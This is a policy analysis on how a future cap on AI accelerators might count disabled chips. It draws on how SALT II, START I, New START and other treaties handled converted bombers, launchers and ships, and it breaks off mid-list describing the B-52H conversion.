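# Marks that show an AI chip has been disabled: lessons from converted bombers and launchers

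## Background: counting, conversion and the parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. If states agreed to cap how many accelerators each may hold, they would need to decide when a chip disabled by its owner stops counting and what evidence would persuade the other side that it should. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, faced the same problem with bombers and missile launchers, and their treaties contain several answers. No comparable agreement exists for accelerators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the international proposals for governing AI computing as conceptual or in early negotiation.

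### Why a count needs exceptions

An item's counted capability is the ability that makes it count under an agreement. For a heavy bomber, this is roughly the ability to deliver nuclear weapons at intercontinental range. The other side can seldom observe that ability in a particular aircraft, because a reconnaissance satellite shows the outline of the airframe but not the racks and wiring inside.

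Negotiators therefore counted by type. The two governments signed SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), but never brought it into force. It would have limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Once a side had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), every launcher of that type counted, and every B-52 counted as a heavy bomber. Such a rule is easy to apply because one flight test or known design determines how hundreds of items count, and nobody has to prove what a given silo holds.

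The rule overcounts. A bomber that its owner has stripped of weapons and turned into a tanker still counts toward the cap, so the conversion frees no room. Allowing for real conversions requires an exception, and because the other side counts by what it can see, the exception must also rest on something visible. SALT II exempted airplanes with "functionally related observable differences" (FRODs), which are visible differences that indicate whether an airplane can perform the counted mission. The later treaties, START I (1991) and New START (2010), used the term "distinguishable", which also covers differences that inspectors see on the ground. SALT II also made a cruder exception by naming 177 old American launchers, out of service and partly dismantled, that would not count.

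By convention, New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists (2010) put the maximum load at 6 to 20 weapons, depending on the aircraft. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so a count of loaded weapons would have been zero, which was also plainly wrong. For missiles, START I had attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type, but New START counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on each missile, and inspectors could confirm the number at the base. An agreement on chips would also have to choose between attributing a number to each model and measuring it on each unit.

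Conversion removes the capability that makes an item count but leaves the item useful for something else. Elimination destroys an item or makes it inoperable, which permanently removes it from the count. Storage takes an item out of service but leaves its capability intact, so the item normally stays in the count.

Accelerators are easy to switch off and store, so the treaty rules on stored weapons are relevant. The *New START Treaty* limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. According to the US analysis, the second limit guarded against "break out", in which a party builds up idle launchers and loads them when it chooses. START I had no numerical limit on most stored missiles, but a stored missile remained subject to the treaty until its owner made it inoperable for its original purpose, according to the *Article-by-Article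 Analysis* of that treaty. By the same reasoning, unplugged accelerators in a warehouse would count in full.

### The parts of an accelerator

Training a large model means adjusting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, in many small steps. Each step multiplies large tables of numbers, calculates the error in the result, and corrects the weights. The parts of an accelerator contribute to this work in different ways, and some do not contribute at all.

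The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, it holds about 80 billion transistors. Most of them form cores that repeat one operation, called multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the logic die, inside the same package. It holds the weights and intermediate results and supplies them to the cores. The memory and the logic die both sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the thousands of fine wires between them. The interposer does no computation, but without it the memory could not deliver data fast enough to keep the cores busy.

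Links connect accelerators to each other; Nvidia's version is called NVLink. Large models need them because they do not fit in one package. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H200, the H100's successor with more memory, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 15 of them, and training needs room for much else. The accelerators split the model between them and exchange results over the links at every step.

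All of this sits on a circuit board that supplies power (up to 700 watts for an H200), gives the cooling equipment a surface to attach to and connects the package to the rest of the server.

The remaining parts do no arithmetic. A fuse is an on-chip element that the manufacturer can program only once, and it stores a setting such as which cores are switched off. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and configures the chip. It also gives access to the chip's own measurements. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power use, though engineers designed them for debugging and not to withstand tampering. Many accelerators also hold a secret key, a number that never leaves the chip and lets it sign a report on its identity and state (hardware attestation). A chip could train a model without the key, but the key matters to an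 arms-control agreement because it can provide evidence.

### Total processing performance

For bombers the counted capability was a mission. For chips the nearest equivalent in law is a speed, total processing performance (TPP), which the US government uses in its export controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the input numbers. The factor of 2 reflects that each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by b keeps a maker from raising the score merely by quoting speed on very short ones. If a chip handles several lengths, its score is the highest result. The score excludes the higher speeds that makers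 advertise for data full of zeros, which the chip can skip.

The H200 makes a convenient example. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by a data-centre services company, gives its speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Makers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so this is 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. The calculation is then:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

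The US controls that began in October 2022 used a TPP threshold of 4,800. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would have to lose about 70 per cent of its arithmetic performance to fall below that. A later version of the rule added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. It catches a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 if its die is small enough. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 is under both limits.

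AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl, which puts it less than one per cent below the limit. Such narrow margins are a problem for a rule on disabled chips. If an agreement drew its line at 21,000, the owner of a chip rated at 21,500 could take it out of the count by switching off a few cores, and would keep nearly all of its capability. A mark of disablement would therefore have to show how much capability is left, and the agreement would have to require that amount to be well below the line.

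Capping summed performance would avoid the cliff edge. Under one condition in the 2026 rule, the total TPP of any given product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. If a stockpile cap used the same unit, an accelerator that had lost half its cores would count for half as much as before. But the other side would then have to verify a quantity for each chip, which is harder than verifying which of two classes a chip belongs in.

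### Memory bandwidth and links

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate when nothing holds it up. In practice something often does. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), on an early Google accelerator, uses a simple model of this, the roofline:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is how much arithmetic a program does on each byte it fetches from memory. A program that does little arithmetic per byte has to wait for data, so faster cores would not help it. On that early chip, a program needed 1,350 operations per byte before arithmetic, rather than memory, limited its speed. Memory limited two of the three kinds of neural network that the engineers ran.

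The H100 and the H200 show how much TPP can leave out. The figures come from *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a metering system for AI computing. The TPP row is calculated from the paper's rounded speeds.

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 |
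| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Link bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP. For a program that does 100 operations per byte, however, the roofline gives 335 trillion operations per second on the H100 and 480 trillion on the H200, a gain of 43 per cent that comes entirely from memory. At 300 operations per byte, the two would perform equally. The paper combines five specifications into one index, on which the H200 scores 1.26 and the H100 scores 1.00, but warns that the specifications of single chips do not determine what a whole server delivers. Its example is the Xiyun C500, a Chinese accelerator whose links join chips in groups of two or four rather than in one group of eight.

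Nvidia has already sold chips with slowed links. The A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, contained basically the same chips as the unrestricted models but had slower links. They were just as fast at arithmetic on short numbers, so their TPP was the same.

A count based on TPP alone would not change if an owner removed a chip's memory or cut its links. An H200 without its HBM could hardly train anything, but its logic die still has all its cores, so a calculation from the core count gives the same 15,832. An H200 with its links cut still runs small models by itself at full speed, but it works poorly in the large groups of chips that train the biggest models. If missing memory or severed links are to take a chip out of the count, the definition of counted capability has to include memory bandwidth and link bandwidth from the start. The January 2026 rule goes some way in this direction.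 It limits memory bandwidth alongside TPP, and applicants must also report link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power.

### Three questions about any mark

Whether a mark could take an accelerator out of the count depends on whether the mark is tied to the counted capability, whether the other side can see or check it, and how much time, money, skill and equipment reversal would take.

One mark used under New START does badly on the first and third questions but was still acceptable. Eliminated mobile missile launchers that remained at declared sites had to carry a paint scheme that distinguished them from working launchers in satellite images. Paint doesn't affect whether a vehicle can launch a missile, and a crew could repaint the vehicle in a day. The paint was enough because the owner had already made the vehicle inoperable by other means, and it only had to keep the other side from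 mistaking the vehicle for a working launcher. A new model number printed on an accelerator's lid would be a similar mark. It could help inspectors sort chips that they already had good reason to believe were disabled, but that reason would have to come from other evidence.

Chips are at a disadvantage on the second question. Satellites can photograph a bomber parked in the open, but an accelerator sits in a server inside a building, where satellites cannot show whether someone has blown a fuse in it. The other side would have to handle the chip, test it, or trust a report from it. Published specifications are a poor substitute for these checks. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes that some comparison tables give the C500's memory bandwidth as 18 terabytes per second, although the width and speed of its memory connection allow only about 1.84.

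The cost of reversal has to be judged against a state's resources and for a whole stockpile. If restoring one chip cost $500, restoring 100,000 would cost $50 million, which would deter few governments. Repairs that needed a scarce type of factory or took many months would be a more serious obstacle. Ansari separates commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and states as adversaries, and argues that because absolute protection against a state is out of reach, hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace. That seems right, but a trace is useful only if inspectors find it in time, so the faster chips can be restored, the more often inspectors have to return.

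## Treaty texts: when a converted weapon left the count

SALT II (1979) defined the difference that would remove a bomber from the count and left the procedures for later talks. START I (1991) prescribed the changes in detail, and New START (2010) let the owner choose many of them again. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention covered other weapons, but their rules for converted aircraft and factories are useful for comparison. Few of these treaties required a conversion to be permanent.

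### SALT II: two standards for bombers

Much of the detail in SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, is in its Agreed Statements and Common Understandings, explanatory notes that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed together with the treaty. The Fourth Agreed Statement on heavy bombers starts from the rule of counting by type, which applied to the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Airplanes of these types were left out of the count only if they had functionally related observable differences (FRODs) "which indicate that they cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber".

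The First Common Understanding required that each side be able to verify these differences by national technical means, meaning its own monitoring systems, chiefly reconnaissance satellites. SALT II provided for no on-site inspections, so a change that satellites could not detect did not count under the treaty, even if it had thoroughly disabled the airplane. The parties could take "cooperative measures" to make verification by satellite more effective. The text gives no examples, but parking the converted airplanes in the open would presumably have been one.

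The difference also had to relate to the bomber's mission. A bomber rebuilt without bomb-bay doors would have had a good claim to exemption if satellite photographs showed that the doors were missing, but a special paint scheme would not have been enough.

SALT II also had to distinguish heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles from ordinary ones. Within its overall ceiling on launchers and bombers, it set a lower ceiling of 1,320 on a narrower group, chiefly launchers for missiles with several independently targeted warheads and bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A B-52 equipped for such cruise missiles counted under both ceilings, while an ordinary B-52 counted only under the overall one. A future type of bomber would have needed FRODs to stay out of the lower ceiling. For the four listed types, an ordinary bomber only had to be "distinguishable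 on the basis of externally observable differences" from the cruise-missile carriers, and those differences did not have to affect its ability to carry the missiles. The same looser rule applied to bombers equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles.

The treaty gives no reason for the concession. One likely reason is that the two kinds of B-52 were nearly the same airplane, so satellite images would show few functional differences. A mistake would also have done less damage here, because a cruise-missile carrier mistaken for an ordinary B-52 still counted under the higher ceiling, whereas a bomber mistaken for a tanker would not have counted under any limit. The damage could still have been considerable, because SALT II allowed each side an average of up to 28 long-range cruise missiles per equipped bomber.

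The Soviet Union already used 31 of its Myasishchev airplanes as tankers, but all 31 would have counted as heavy bombers under SALT II because the treaty listed the Myasishchev as a heavy bomber type. The Soviet Union agreed to give them functionally related observable differences (FRODs) within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but SALT II never entered into force.

The Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95, stayed out of the count without any such change. The Fifth Agreed Statement classed it, in its current configuration, as a different type of airplane, to which the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply. The negotiators added that this set no precedent for other airplanes, and the Soviet Union remained free to improve the Tupolev-142 as an anti-submarine system. Exempting an airplane by name is quick to negotiate, but this exception depended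 on a configuration that the text mentions without describing. If the Soviet Union had modified the airplane, the United States would have had to judge for itself whether the exception still held.

Under SALT II, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one. This was a weak test, but the treaty also banned converting drones into long-range cruise missiles or the reverse. Its restrictions on converting aircraft into bombers were weaker. It prohibited converting "aircraft other than bombers" into airplanes that could perform a heavy bomber's mission, but it defined a bomber by what its type was originally equipped for, so the prohibition seems not to have covered a tanker made from a bomber.

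Article VI of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* applied the treaty's limits to arms in storage, in reserve and undergoing conversion. An item stayed in the count until its owner dismantled or destroyed it, or removed it from the count under "procedures to be agreed upon". The two governments were to write those procedures in the Standing Consultative Commission, their permanent forum for such questions, and report there at least twice a year on completed and continuing work.

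Conversions that added capability counted sooner than those that removed it. When a side converted a fixed launcher to hold missiles with several independently targeted warheads, the launcher came under the stricter ceiling as soon as the work reached a stage that "first definitely indicates" the conversion. A loss of capability counted only at the end of an agreed procedure. This asymmetry is sensible for a cap, which is meant to prevent undercounting.

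### START I: definitions and a separate limit

According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, two items are "distinguishable" under START I if they differ "on the basis of the totality of functional differences and external differences". Satellites and other national technical means may be enough to observe the differences. If the inspecting party finds that evidence inconclusive, the test is what inspectors can see on the ground.

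The analysis also explains that a functional difference is always necessary, because only a functional difference makes one item truly different from another. If that difference is out of sight, such as an altered weapons bay behind closed doors, the owner must add an external difference. Inspectors must always be able to see the external difference, but it need not show up in satellite photographs, and the owner doesn't have to display the item for satellites. Under START I the decisive change could therefore be inside the airplane, but the owner had to let foreign inspectors onto the base.

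The owner chose the distinguishing features of its bombers and showed them to the other side at an exhibition. The United States read the treaty as implying that these features had to be "meaningful" rather than trivial. A dissatisfied party could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing body. The commission could only negotiate, so this recourse was a weak safeguard by itself.

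Conversion could produce two kinds of airplane relevant here. A "heavy bomber equipped for non-nuclear armaments" carried only non-nuclear weapons and met the treaty's conversion requirements. It also had to be "non-modern", meaning that the first bomber of its type had arrived at an air base more than ten years earlier, so a state could not build a new type of bomber and immediately declare part of the fleet non-nuclear. A "former heavy bomber" was a reconnaissance, tanker or jamming airplane with no air-to-surface weapons. It had to meet the conversion requirements even if it had been built for that role from the start on a bomber's airframe.

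START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads attributed to them. Neither kind of converted airplane counted toward those totals, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* describes both as still subject to "all Treaty constraints and numerical limitations that apply to converted items". Article IV limited each side to a combined total of 75 non-nuclear heavy bombers, former heavy bombers and training bombers.

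Without the separate limit, a side could have converted hundreds of bombers and kept them as a reserve, so the other side would have had to be sure that each conversion would be hard to undo. The limit made this less important, because even secretly reconverting the whole fleet would have returned at most 75 bombers to nuclear service.

### The conversion procedure in START I

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) contains START I's detailed rules. How much the owner had to change a bomber depended on what it carried and what it was to become.

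- To turn a bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles into one for other nuclear weapons, the owner had to modify every weapons bay equipped for those missiles so that it could not carry them. The owner also had to remove or modify the external joints for attaching the missiles and their pylons, which are the mounts that hold weapons under a wing.
- To make a bomber non-nuclear, the owner had to do the same for all nuclear weapons.
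- To make it a tanker or another kind of former heavy bomber, the owner had to extend the changes to conventional air-to-surface weapons.

A cruise-missile bomber being converted into a tanker needed all of these changes. The protocol required that the bay or joint be incapable of carrying a given weapon, but let the owner choose how to do this. Welding a plate across the bay or rebuilding it at a smaller size could each have met the wording, though the plate would be much easier to undo.

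After converting a bomber, the owner could not fly it and had to move it directly to a viewing site at the conversion facility. The owner also had to notify the other side, which had 20 days from the bomber's arrival to inspect it. The bomber changed category only when the inspection was complete or the 20 days had run out.

The inspection team leader and an escort from the host country signed a factual report that the inspection was complete, but inspectors did not rule on compliance at the site. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* explains that the equivalent report on destroyed missiles was not the inspecting side's official judgment, which came only after officials in the capital had studied the report. A government could therefore accept the physical evidence and still withhold political acceptance.

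The rule on attachment joints needed interpretation. One difficult case was the Bison-B, a former heavy bomber of the same Myasishchev family as the SALT II tankers, which still had joints under its wings or body that might have held weapons. Another was the Bear-H16, a version of the Tupolev-95 with an extra joint under each wing. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) records that the parties settled both cases in May 1996 with an agreed statement that the joints "are not now, and are not intended to be used in the future" for long-range nuclear cruise missiles or their pylons.

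That is a promise about use, and inspectors can't check intentions. The protocol's general rule concerned what the airplane could physically carry. For extra joints on some B-52Hs, the same statement also offered physical evidence, because inspectors could measure the distance between the joints and see that a cruise-missile pylon would not fit. Measurement is the better model for agreements between parties that don't trust each other's word.

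### New START: the owner chooses the method

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes New START's conversion and elimination provisions as "far less demanding" than those of START I, with far more flexibility for both sides. A launcher or bomber stopped counting toward the limits once its owner had made it unable to use the weapons it had been counted for. The owner could largely choose the method, provided the other side could confirm the result.

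The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the procedure, which for a heavy bomber ran as follows.

1. The owner chose a method. It could use one of the two that the treaty's protocol listed or develop its own.
2. The owner notified the other side that work had begun and specified the method. If the method was new, the details were due within five days of the start.
3. The other side could question a new method in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's standing body. The owner then had to demonstrate it, with drawings and photographs or, if both agreed, on site. The owner did not have to stop work in the meantime.
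4. After the first conversion of a given type, the owner held an exhibition, where the other side learned the converted bomber's distinguishing features. Later conversions of that type needed no new exhibition.
5. The owner moved each converted bomber to a viewing site and kept it on the ground for 30 days so that the other side could inspect it.
6. Once the conversion was complete and confirmed, the owner could use the bomber for any purpose consistent with the treaty.

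The owner could develop new ways to destroy a missile silo, convert a submarine's launch tube or convert a bomber, but had to follow the listed procedures to eliminate solid-fuelled missiles, mobile launchers and submarine launch tubes. For bombers, the protocol referred to modifying "external attachments", where START I had used the term "external attachment joints". According to the US analysis, the negotiators chose the wider term so that the owner could alter other parts of the mounting and leave the joint alone.

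Steps 3 and 6 together left a gap. The owner could continue with a method that the other side had questioned, but the rule also required results that the other side could confirm. If the inspecting side said it could not confirm them, the text gave no outside authority the power to decide. Russia later complained that it could not confirm the conversion of B-52Hs and Trident launch tubes.

| | START I | New START |
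|---|---|---|
| Method for converting a bomber | Prescribed results for weapons bays and external joints | A listed method or one the owner develops |
| Time to inspect a converted bomber | 20 days | 30 days |
| Separate limit on converted bombers | 75, together with training bombers | None |
| Eliminating a bomber | Cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |
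| Display of the wreck to satellites | 90 days, or until an inspection | 60 days |
| Bomber disabled beyond repair | Owner still had to eliminate it | Treated as eliminated |

New START had looser rules but still kept converted bombers under watch. Non-nuclear bombers had to be distinguishable from nuclear bombers of the same type, and each side recorded the distinguishing features in a shared database. The parties updated the whole database every six months and reported changes to a bomber's distinguishing features within five days, so an inspector could compare the airplane with its declared description years later. A base that no longer held treaty items remained open to inspection as a formerly declared facility, which made it harder to use as a hidden workshop.

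Once a country had converted or eliminated its last nuclear-equipped bomber of a type, the whole type left the treaty's limits. This also removed the main safeguard, which was comparing converted bombers with nuclear-equipped ones of the same type. The negotiators anticipated this for the B-1B, which the United States planned to convert completely. An Agreed Statement added verification and transparency measures that would apply after the last conversion.

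### Helicopters, trainers and chemical plants

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) capped five kinds of equipment held by NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including attack helicopters and combat aircraft. Classifying helicopters under its helicopter protocol was harder than classifying weapons under the strategic treaties, because the same model might serve as an attack helicopter in one army and a transport in another. The treaty defined an attack helicopter as one equipped with guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming and firing them.

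The conversion procedure followed from that definition. A state could recategorise a multi-purpose attack helicopter as a combat support helicopter, which did not count, by removing the fittings for guided weapons and the fire-control and aiming systems, including their wiring. If a fitting was part of the airframe, the owner could leave it in place but had to make it unusable for guided weapons. The helicopter could keep its guns and unguided rockets. A state could not recategorise helicopters designed specifically for attack in this way. The negotiators also made an exception by name, as SALT II's had for the Tupolev-142, which allowed the Soviet Union to hold up to 100 Mi-24s of two versions outside the count for tasks such as reconnaissance and chemical sampling.

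A separate CFE protocol let owners remove combat-capable training aircraft of certain listed models from the count by disarming them. This meant taking out their weapon fittings, weapon-control and aiming equipment, and electronic-warfare and reconnaissance systems. Other parties could send inspectors to certify the work. No more than 550 aircraft could leave the count this way, a cap that served the same purpose as START I's limit of 75.

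The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) was stricter. It required states to destroy their chemical weapons production plants. A state could convert a plant instead only if it showed a compelling need to use it for permitted purposes. The Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member, decided on each request.

Under the Convention, a converted plant had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any ordinary civilian facility that did not handle the chemicals on the Convention's most restricted list. No chemical plant could meet a requirement that conversion be irreversible, since a determined state can always adapt a civilian factory. Making a converted plant harder to restore would also gain the other parties little if the state already had ordinary plants that it could adapt with equal effort. Inspectors had access to the plant for ten years after the conversion,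 and the Convention's Executive Council then decided what further checks the plant needed.

### Permanence and the cost of reversal

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of these texts that set a standard for how difficult a conversion must be to reverse. SALT II required signs that a bomber "cannot" perform its mission, and START I and New START required that it be "incapable" of carrying certain weapons. Those words describe the airplane's condition on the day of the inspection. A state with a bomber factory could later cut open a sealed bay or fit a new pylon. The CFE rules were no stricter in this respect, since mechanics can put back the wiring and aiming equipment they removed.

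START I had different rules for eliminating a bomber, and these took repair into account. The crew had to sever the tail "at a location obviously not an assembly joint". An assembly joint is where the factory joined two sections, so a cut there would leave two sound parts and an obvious way to reconnect them. A cut through continuous structure takes much longer to repair.

The same concern shaped the rules for truck-mounted missile launchers. The owner had to remove the mechanism that raised the missile, cut its framework in two, and shorten the vehicle's chassis by at least 0.78 metres. It could not then attach anything that lengthened the chassis. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* traces this ban to an experience under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, when the Soviet side welded sections back onto launchers for its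 SS-23 missile after completing the elimination procedures. Because the cut alone had not prevented this, the negotiators of START I also prohibited the repair.

Some of the most useful rules limited a visible dimension that the counted capability depended on. Under START I, a side could keep using a submarine after eliminating its missile launchers, but it had to remove either the whole missile section or the tubes and surrounding parts of the hull, and fit a replacement without those tubes. The rebuilt submarine could have no vertical tube wide enough for that side's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. Inspectors did not need to know what the owner planned to put in a tube, because a narrower tube could not hold a counted missile.

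The 1993 *Treaty on Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (START II), which never entered into force, would similarly have let the owner of a heavy-missile silo destroy it or convert it for a smaller missile, provided that the converted silo could not launch a heavy missile again.

Partly destroying a bomber could also remove it from START I's main limits. A side could turn it into a ground trainer, on which crews practise without flying, by removing the whole vertical stabiliser or at least a third of each wing. The airplane remained under the treaty, and an owner that no longer wanted it as a trainer had to eliminate it completely. The owner was therefore never permitted to make it a flying bomber again, which is as close as START I came to a one-way conversion.

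New START made the cost of reversal part of the definition of elimination. An item that was "disabled beyond repair" left the count. According to the US analysis, this covered damage that would cost so much to repair that recovery was impractical, even if it was possible in principle.

The analysis gives no figure, and it is the American government's explanation of the treaty, so Russia might have drawn the line elsewhere. The standard also depends on circumstances, since repairing a crashed bomber may be a poor use of money in an ordinary year but worthwhile in a crisis, when a new aircraft would take too long to build. START I, too, let the owner judge whether an item was disabled, but it then required the owner to cut the item up under the usual elimination procedures and inspections. Its negotiators did not have to agree on when a repair becomes too expensive, because the wreck had to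 be destroyed whatever the estimate was.

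## Implementation record: converted bombers, missile tubes and a warship

Japan disabled the battleship Hiei to satisfy a treaty, then rebuilt it for war after the treaty lapsed, as a treaty partner might fear. The United States has not reversed its conversions under START I and New START, though New START ended on 5 February 2026. Russia accepted some of those conversions and disputed others, and the physical changes partly explain which ones it accepted.

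### Hiei, 1930 to 1940

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required Britain, the United States and Japan to dispose of nine older capital ships, the largest class of warship. Each country could keep one as a training ship if it reduced the ship's fighting power as the treaty specified. The owner had to remove the conning tower, the belt of armour along the sides and all but three of the main gun turrets, and remove or wreck enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots.

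Japan had only Hiei to dispose of, and chose to keep it. The dockyard took out one of the four turrets, the side armour and most of the boilers, which cut the top speed from about 27 knots to 18. These changes reduced the ship's ability to fight. The missing turret would have been obvious in any photograph, but the missing boilers were out of sight. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so the other navies relied on Japan's own reports and on what their officers could see in port or at sea.

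Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the system of naval limits, which ended two years later. Work on restoring Hiei began at about the time the limits ended and finished in January 1940. The dockyard put back the fourth turret and the armour and installed new boilers and engines. The ship could then reach almost 30 knots, faster than before its conversion. It escorted the aircraft carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and sank off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

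Hiei's restoration took more than three years, but much of that time went on modernisation. Japan had already modernised Hiei's three sister ships, which no treaty had disabled, in roughly two years each, so undoing the treaty changes probably added about a year. The earlier work would also have made the restoration easier, because the navy had recent plans for the class and experience of carrying them out. A disabled item is easier to restore while its owner is still maintaining or improving intact items of the same type.

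Britain and the United States disabled the Iron Duke and the Wyoming under the same rules, and neither ship returned to service as a battleship. The physical requirements were the same for all three countries, so the outcomes differed because of what each country wanted once the limits were gone. The London conversions did cause a delay, since the ship was completed five years after the notice of withdrawal and the other powers could use that time to build.

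### The B-1B: a weld and two missing connectors

The B-1B is an American bomber designed for nuclear weapons. The US Air Force ended its nuclear mission in 1994, but the airplane still counted as a nuclear-equipped bomber under START I for another 13 years, because changing its mission did not count as converting it. The physical conversion began in November 2007, under START I, and finished in March 2011, a month after New START entered into force.

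According to the Air Force, mechanics first welded a metal sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of external pylon mountings, so the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles no longer fitted. They then removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay. Only nuclear weapons used these connectors, which carried the signal that prepares a weapon for arming.

An inspector could check both changes by eye. The sleeve filled a hole that the pylon needed, so its effect was clear without knowing anything about American electronics. Removing the connectors was weaker evidence, because an inspector could see that they were gone but had to accept the American account of what they had been for. The United States showed a converted B-1B to Russian officials in March 2011, and New START's Agreed Statement on the B-1B allowed further checks.

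In principle, a workshop could reverse the conversion by cutting out the sleeve and fitting new connectors, though grinding a weld out of a part that bears a missile's weight would presumably mean repairing and testing the structure around it. A larger obstacle was probably that by 2011 the Air Force had gone 17 years without maintaining the B-1B's nuclear equipment or training its crews for nuclear missions. Anyone secretly restoring the bomber's nuclear role would have had to rebuild the maintenance and training as well as the hardware.

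Russia appears to have accepted the result, since its later complaints do not mention the B-1B. Two differences from the B-52H may explain this. The United States converted every B-1B, so a nuclear-equipped one seen at any base would have been a violation, and the weld was a mechanical obstacle that inspectors could see.

### Four submarines rebuilt for cruise missiles

The 18 Ohio-class submarines were each built with 24 vertical tubes for Trident ballistic missiles. Between 2002 and 2007 the US Navy converted the four oldest, the Ohio, Michigan, Florida and Georgia, to carry non-nuclear cruise missiles. According to the defence news site 19FortyFive, the Navy fitted 22 of the tubes on each boat to hold seven Tomahawk cruise missiles apiece, or 154 per boat, and adapted the other two so that special forces could leave and re-enter the submarine underwater.

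The conversion changed the boats' role but left the tubes at their full width. Under START I, a submarine's tubes stopped counting only if the owner removed them or the section of hull that held them, so all 96 tubes on these four boats still counted as ballistic missile launchers years after the last Trident was removed. The Navy accepted this because it could do so within the treaty's overall limits.

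New START set lower limits but did not count the boats if their tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles, and it provided for exhibitions at which Russia could confirm this. An official looking into an open tube could see inserts for seven small missiles where one large missile had been. The inserts were working equipment, and they showed that the tube had a new use and that a Trident would not fit while they were in place.

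To reverse the conversion, the Navy would have had to lift out the inserts, put back the Trident launch and fire-control equipment, and undo the special-forces compartments. A shipyard could do this, but it would take the boat out of service for a long time and leave the Navy with 154 fewer cruise missiles at sea. The boats' value in their new role was itself an obstacle to reversal. The Navy has since put off retiring them and is studying further extensions, according to 19FortyFive. Russia did not include them in its 2018 complaint.

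An owner has less reason to restore a converted item that does useful work than one that sits idle. The same would apply to accelerators that a company had adapted for a permitted purpose, if that work was worth nearly as much as the forbidden work.

### The B-52H: small parts and outside marks

New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers took effect in February 2018, and the United States declared exactly 800: 454 silos for land-based missiles, 280 submarine tubes and 66 bombers. To get down to 66 bombers, the United States converted nearly half of its remaining B-52Hs, including aircraft in storage.

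Reservists at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana finished converting the first bomber in the summer of 2015, according to *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*, a press release that year from Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates American bombers and land-based missiles. The plan was to convert 30 operational aircraft and 12 in storage in Arizona by early 2017. The converted airplanes could still carry all their conventional weapons.

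The stored aircraft were on the list because an intact bomber in storage still counted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force converted them to avoid having to destroy them. It also puts the remaining nuclear force at 46 B-52Hs and 20 B-2As, which matches the 66 bombers in the declared total.

The conversion itself was a matter of small parts. Russia described it in a 2018 letter to the United States, which *The Wall Street Journal* later published. As TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes the letter, mechanics:

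- removed the nuclear code enabling switch and an interconnection box;
- mounted a plate where the switch had been, to block a replacement;
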